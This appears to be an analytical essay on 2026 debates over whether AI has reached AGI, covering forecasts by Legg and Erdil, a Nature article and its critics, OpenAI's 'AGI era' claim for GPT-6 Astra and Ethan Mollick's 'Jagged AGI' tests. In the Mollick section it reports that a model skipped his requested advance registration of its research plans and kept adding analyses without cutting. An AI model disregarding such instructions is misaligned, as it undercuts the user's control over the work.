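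Legg's full AGI and Erdil's full automation are a closer match. In December 2025 The Decoder reported that Legg expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, at least six years before Erdil's median. Some of this gap may be real disagreement about the speed of progress. But full AGI is a level of ability, whereas full automation presumably includes physical work. Given what Legg said in 2024 about deployment, Legg's date for full automation might be no earlier than Erdil's.

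Much of the apparent disagreement, and possibly most of it, arises because the two forecasts are about different events. Measuring the rest would require each forecaster to forecast the other's event. Erdil hardly looks like a sceptic compared with the surveyed researchers. If full automation means all occupations, Erdil expects it 58 years earlier than they do.

Comparing a forecaster's statements over time requires the same care. In March 2024, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and according to CNA he was still "comfortable" with that figure in September 2026. But in 2024 he described AGI as doing "the sorts of cognitive things people can do and possibly more", which sounds more demanding than minimal AGI. If the definition became easier to meet while the probability stayed at 50%, the forecast became more pessimistic. "By 2028" is also ambiguous because it may or may not include 2028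 itself, and with so little time left, an extra year matters a great deal.

Erdil's dates have moved from about 2055 to 2040, but the first was for AGI and the second for full automation, so the 15-year difference doesn't measure how much Erdil's view changed. The first date comes from a 2025 interview with Patel, in which Erdil put AGI about three decades away. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil describes some past predictions, including those about mathematics, as too conservative.

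## The 2026 announcements that AGI has arrived

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. In 2026 there were two prominent announcements that AI had already reached general intelligence, which is a less demanding standard. In February, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* about what general intelligence requires and concluded that current AI models have it. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his opinion of one product, the model GPT-6 Astra, when he ended a press briefing on it with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

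### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from an informal definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Two of the four are philosophers, and the others work on computer science and linguistics. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the article at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and Erika Johnson summarises it for the University of California. The argument goes roughly like this:

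1. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence. A pocket calculator lacks it, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic.
2. No person can do every cognitive task, and experts make mistakes even in their own fields. General intelligence therefore can't require universal mastery or perfection, and it can't require superintelligence, which no person has.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
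4. Current models have given us more evidence of this kind than we ask of any individual person.
5. Unless we demand more of machines than of people, we should therefore accept that the models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal results in olympiads (elite student competitions), PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers and that few people reach the third. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November arguably belongs in the third tier, although a mathematician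 steered the work.

For the first tier, Johnson cites a test by other San Diego researchers in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified actual people as human. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have identified both as human about equally often, so these judges must have noticed some difference and misread it.

The second step is the most convincing. A standard that excludes every person can't be the one we use when we call people generally intelligent. The fourth step is weaker, because behaviour that is strong evidence of general intelligence in a person can be weak evidence of it in a machine. The more often something without general intelligence would behave the same way, the weaker the evidence is.

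Suppose you think a system is 50% likely to have general intelligence, and that a system with general intelligence would pass a certain test 90% of the time. A pass raises that probability to 95% (0.9 / 0.95) if a system without general intelligence would pass 5% of the time, but only to 60% (0.9 / 1.5) if it would pass 60% of the time. Almost everyone who can win an olympiad medal can also plan a journey and follow a joke, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play champion-level chess and do nothing else.

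Chen and colleagues could reply that many weak results add up. If the tests were independent, ten passes on tests of the second kind would raise the probability to about 98%. But if a model can pass several of them for the same reason, such as having seen similar questions in training, ten passes would raise it much less.

### Known tasks and new ones

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success at known tasks is different from flexible competence in new situations, which is what "general" originally meant. Developers can train a model on a benchmark or on similar material, and the model may then do badly on problems that differ only slightly. The paper cites medical studies in which models answered accurately even when key information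 was missing, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

This objection was well supported when the *Nature* article came out. The next month, the best models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and the average person did far better. The objection is much weaker now. By September, Astra was learning nearly all of those games with fewer actions than the median successful player, and AI systems have since solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, whose answers can't have been in their training data. It is still unclear how models cope with new situations that have no fixed rules and no clear way to check an answer.

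Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Both are weak evidence about intelligence, because the first is a forecast and the second depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on what the models can do. They also say that AI can do few of the tasks in a typical job, but their figures date from 2023, well before the models that Chen and colleagues were writing about.

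A comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources provides better evidence. The two groups often gave the same final ratings. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models answered confidently even when they were told the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on behaviour. However, overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by recording more than the final answer, so the result is a better argument for more thorough tests than for giving up on tests.

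Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models give false answers by noting that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. That is true, but a commenter on Daily Nous notes that a philosophy professor can roughly describe the limits of their own knowledge, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. The two positions are compatible. A person who often misremembers still has general intelligence, but an employer might prefer someone who knows when to say "I'm not sure".

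### Human tasks, with exceptions

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the article. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. Some of those tasks involve moving and acting in the physical world, which a language model can't do. The article describes critics who raise this as biased towards humans, but Story replies that Chen and colleagues chose the human standard themselves.

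They reply that intelligence doesn't depend on a body. They point out that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. He adds that the alien example shows only that a being without a body could be intelligent, not that it could have *general* intelligence.

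The simplest way to remove the inconsistency would be to say that "cognitive tasks" exclude physical ones, as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI do. This would narrow the claim. It would also make the claim easier to check, because a robot's failure to make coffee would no longer refute it.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who also commented on Daily Nous, rejects the third step. In principle, a machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its output would be perfect, but nobody would call the machine intelligent. Maudlin concludes that good output is never enough by itself to show intelligence. He argues that we infer other people are intelligent partly because we know they are people, whose brains presumably work much as ours do, and that using this knowledge isn't bias.

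No one could build the table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice but says this doesn't matter, because the example makes a point about concepts.

The lookup-table argument shows that behaving intelligently isn't the same as being intelligent. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. A table of all the answers would be larger than the universe, so any real system that answers a huge range of new questions must do something more economical than storing them all. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can do this too, and cites language models as proof. That assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

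Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Vannacci argues that we don't need to suppose a language model is intelligent, because we can explain its behaviour by its known mechanism, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text, and that we have no such explanation for people. On this view, showing that a machine has general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

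This test seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells, people would fail it too, but they would be no less intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* piece, says in Johnson's account that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

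### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman's statements about Astra at the briefing on 3 September varied in strength. According to Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would say that AGI arrived at about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model".

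Greg Brockman said he would leave it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. He then made his most direct statement, "I think we're there", which The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes from the Washington Post. The closing line, which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, has no such hedge.

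Most of these statements are hard to test. A feeling that is "not unreasonable" can still be mistaken. The prediction about what people will say in a couple of years is testable, but it is about how they will use a word. Brockman makes a claim about what the model can do only when he says "I think we're there," and that claim depends on the definition of AGI. The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI governance at the University of Sydney, asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

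OpenAI's written announcement was more cautious about AGI. The company called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but used the term AGI only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim to AGI.

The announcement also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of models against experienced professionals. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* presents this as odd because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The launch materials therefore lacked the result most relevant to the Charter's definition, though the omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

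Judging by other results in the announcement, if Astra was AGI in September, some other models probably were too. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. Three of Anthropic's models scored higher than both, led by Claude Fable 5.1 with 65.7. Live Science also reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA, the test in which AI judges compare models' office work.

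Brockman chose Astra for its use of computers. Forlini reports him saying that it can fill out forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages, "often at superhuman speed". This is an advance towards the autonomy that the Charter requires. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. But speed doesn't show how well Astra does the work compared with people, and neither OSWorld score comes with a human baseline.

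The best evidence for Brockman's claim is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which makes the test, doesn't accept the score as proof of AGI. It took the same position when it launched the test, so it didn't adopt this view because Astra did well. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

Some critics also distrust the figures. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers saw changes of this kind as a sign of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results offer a simpler explanation. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower, and OpenAI's announcement says it reports the best score at any setting. Choosing the best of six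 settings inflates a model's score, but here it added only 1.3 points to the result at maximum effort.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't show that the claim is false. Information Age reports that the company, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, who wrote that "AGI has arrived", heads Nvidia, which supplies chips to OpenAI. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, though he also suggested it was "sort of" here.

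### Does beating people at many things amount to general intelligence?

Outperforming people isn't necessary for general intelligence. A ten-year-old does worse than most adults at nearly every cognitive task, but nobody doubts that the child has general intelligence. Children impress us because they can make a start on almost anything and get better at it.

Outperforming people at many tasks isn't sufficient either. A thousand specialised programs, one for chess, one for translating Hungarian, one for reading mammograms and so on, could be combined with a switch that sends each task to the right program. This bundle could beat the best person at each of those tasks and still be useless at a new one. Its breadth would come from the people who chose the tasks.

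*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to research on human intelligence tests, where the term has a definition. Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and called the common factor *g*. Because *g* describes how scores on different tests vary together across people, a model's high total across many benchmarks doesn't show that it has anything similar. The paper also cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that developers can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough data, without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

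*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that better benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover all of them. That goes a little too far, because benchmarks that cover only some of the requirements still provide some evidence. A system that failed most benchmarks would be a worse candidate for general intelligence than one that passed them.

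Tasks are most informative when someone chooses them after the developers have finished the system. Suppose testers draw 60 tasks at random from a wide pool that the developers have never seen, and the system passes them all. If its true success rate over the pool were below 95%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The bundle of a thousand programs would almost certainly fail such a test, unless its tasks covered nearly the whole pool. The conclusion applies only to the pool, though, and nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from.

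Current models have considerable generality. Astra learned games that it had never seen, and the same model writes software and proves theorems. Whether that amounts to "general intelligence" depends partly on where one draws the line, and Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

In the newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition of AGI excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. Mollick answered "almost" and called the model "Jagged AGI", with abilities that still fell well behind people's in important parts of many tasks.

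Mollick gave the model open-ended projects instead of benchmark questions.

| Project | Result | Shortcomings | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short film made entirely with code | Finished from a single request | None mentioned | A human expert working the same way |
| Turning a tiny keyboard into a games console | Six working games on the first try | None mentioned | None |
| A business to earn $20,000 a year | A plausible plan, with research on 201 local governments | Mollick stopped it before launch | A team of MBA students |
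| A website based on W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course | Pages on 35 major works, with no major errors found | The first version was dull and the second childish | Months of human work |
| An original research paper | A clever study of fees for registering companies | 182 pages long and not publishable as it stood | Second-year PhD students |

In the research paper, the model found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Other records of business activity didn't change to match, which suggested that many of the extra companies did little business. The model chose the question, found the data and wrote the analysis, and this took less than an hour of Mollick's time. But it didn't register its plans in advance as Mollick had asked, and it responded to every criticism by adding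 another analysis, and never cut anything.

These weaknesses differ from the simple errors earlier models were known for. The model needed someone to tell it that a website was boring or a paper too long. Mollick admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether this is a fault in the AI, a difference in taste or a vague request. A human designer might also have needed two rounds of feedback.

The test is limited evidence about "most human experts", because only one of the five comparisons is with an expert and two are with students. No person did the same projects, and Mollick knew that an AI had done the work. Five projects are also too few to show much about "most tasks". The test is better at showing where a very capable model still needs help, which a single score would hide, and "jagged" is a more useful description than a yes or no would have been.

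### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) decline to answer the question for a different reason. They argue that asking whether AI has reached human-level generality makes little sense because people aren't generally intelligent. Yann LeCun is one of the four authors.

They see two versions of the usual view. In one, an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and understanding what they see. In the other, people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both versions define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of generality.

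Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. An ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively.

The chess example shows that the best human performance is not a natural limit. It doesn't show that people lack generality, which is about how many different things they can learn, not how well they do any one of them. It also doesn't provide an "objective" standard, because calling Carlsen bad at chess only changes the comparison group from people to computer programs.

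Demis Hassabis replied to an earlier version of the argument by accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

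That is true, but it would be true of any learner. A task with 30 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer has about 1.07 billion possible combinations of inputs. In most such tasks the answers follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise every answer. At one answer a second without sleep, that would take 34 years. A computer could easily store the answers, but with 300 inputs no physical machine could. Since every possible mind fails at nearly all such tasks, human failure at them isn't evidence that human minds are especially narrow.

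Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat general ones when resources are limited, and give the protein-folding program AlphaFold as an example. The chess program Stockfish would be another. But the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this, because Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and business plans. So specialised systems may do better in some fields and not in others.

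Their proposed replacement, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", still uses people as the standard. Its formal definition requires a system that can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. If "humans" includes the best person at each task, this definition is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI.

### What a change of wording would settle

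*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and says that the bigger problem is the question itself. Philosophers sometimes test whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed term and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. If both of these terms were banned, several of these disputes would largely disappear.

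Chen and colleagues could resolve Story's objection by saying whether physical tasks count. Clearer definitions would also settle much of the argument between Hassabis and LeCun, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun about what it can learn in a lifetime. If Chen and colleagues claimed only that current models do most text-based tasks at least as well as a typical person, many of their critics might agree. In Information Age, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra matches "all human cognitive capabilities". This doesn't rebut Chen and colleagues, who don't think general intelligence requires all of them.

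Using two different words would narrow the dispute about autonomy but not end it. Conner thinks that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals and pursue them as circumstances change. Chen and colleagues compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers without ever starting a conversation. Separate words would settle whether an oracle qualifies, but anyone who wants to employ an AI agent would still need to know how long it can work on a vague assignment before it needs help.

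Other disagreements are about facts, and new terms wouldn't settle them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect models to fail when conditions change, which can be tested. Walsh has offered to eat a hat if nobody can find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Humanity's First Exam, with its questions about coffee mugs and neon signs, is a promising place to look, but someone would have to give eight-year-olds the same questions.

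Maudlin's objection would also remain, and it isn't clear that any test could settle it. Even if a model matched people on every task anyone could think of, Maudlin would still want to know whether it did so in a sufficiently similar way. Anyone who wanted to know whether the model understood anything would need to consider that question, though an employer could ignore it if the results were good enough.

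Finally, part of the dispute is about what should count as AGI. Rebecca Johnson objects that a definition based on economically valuable work favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and other things that labour markets may not reward. Defining "economically valuable" more precisely would make the Charter's standard easier to apply, but it wouldn't show that the standard is the right one.
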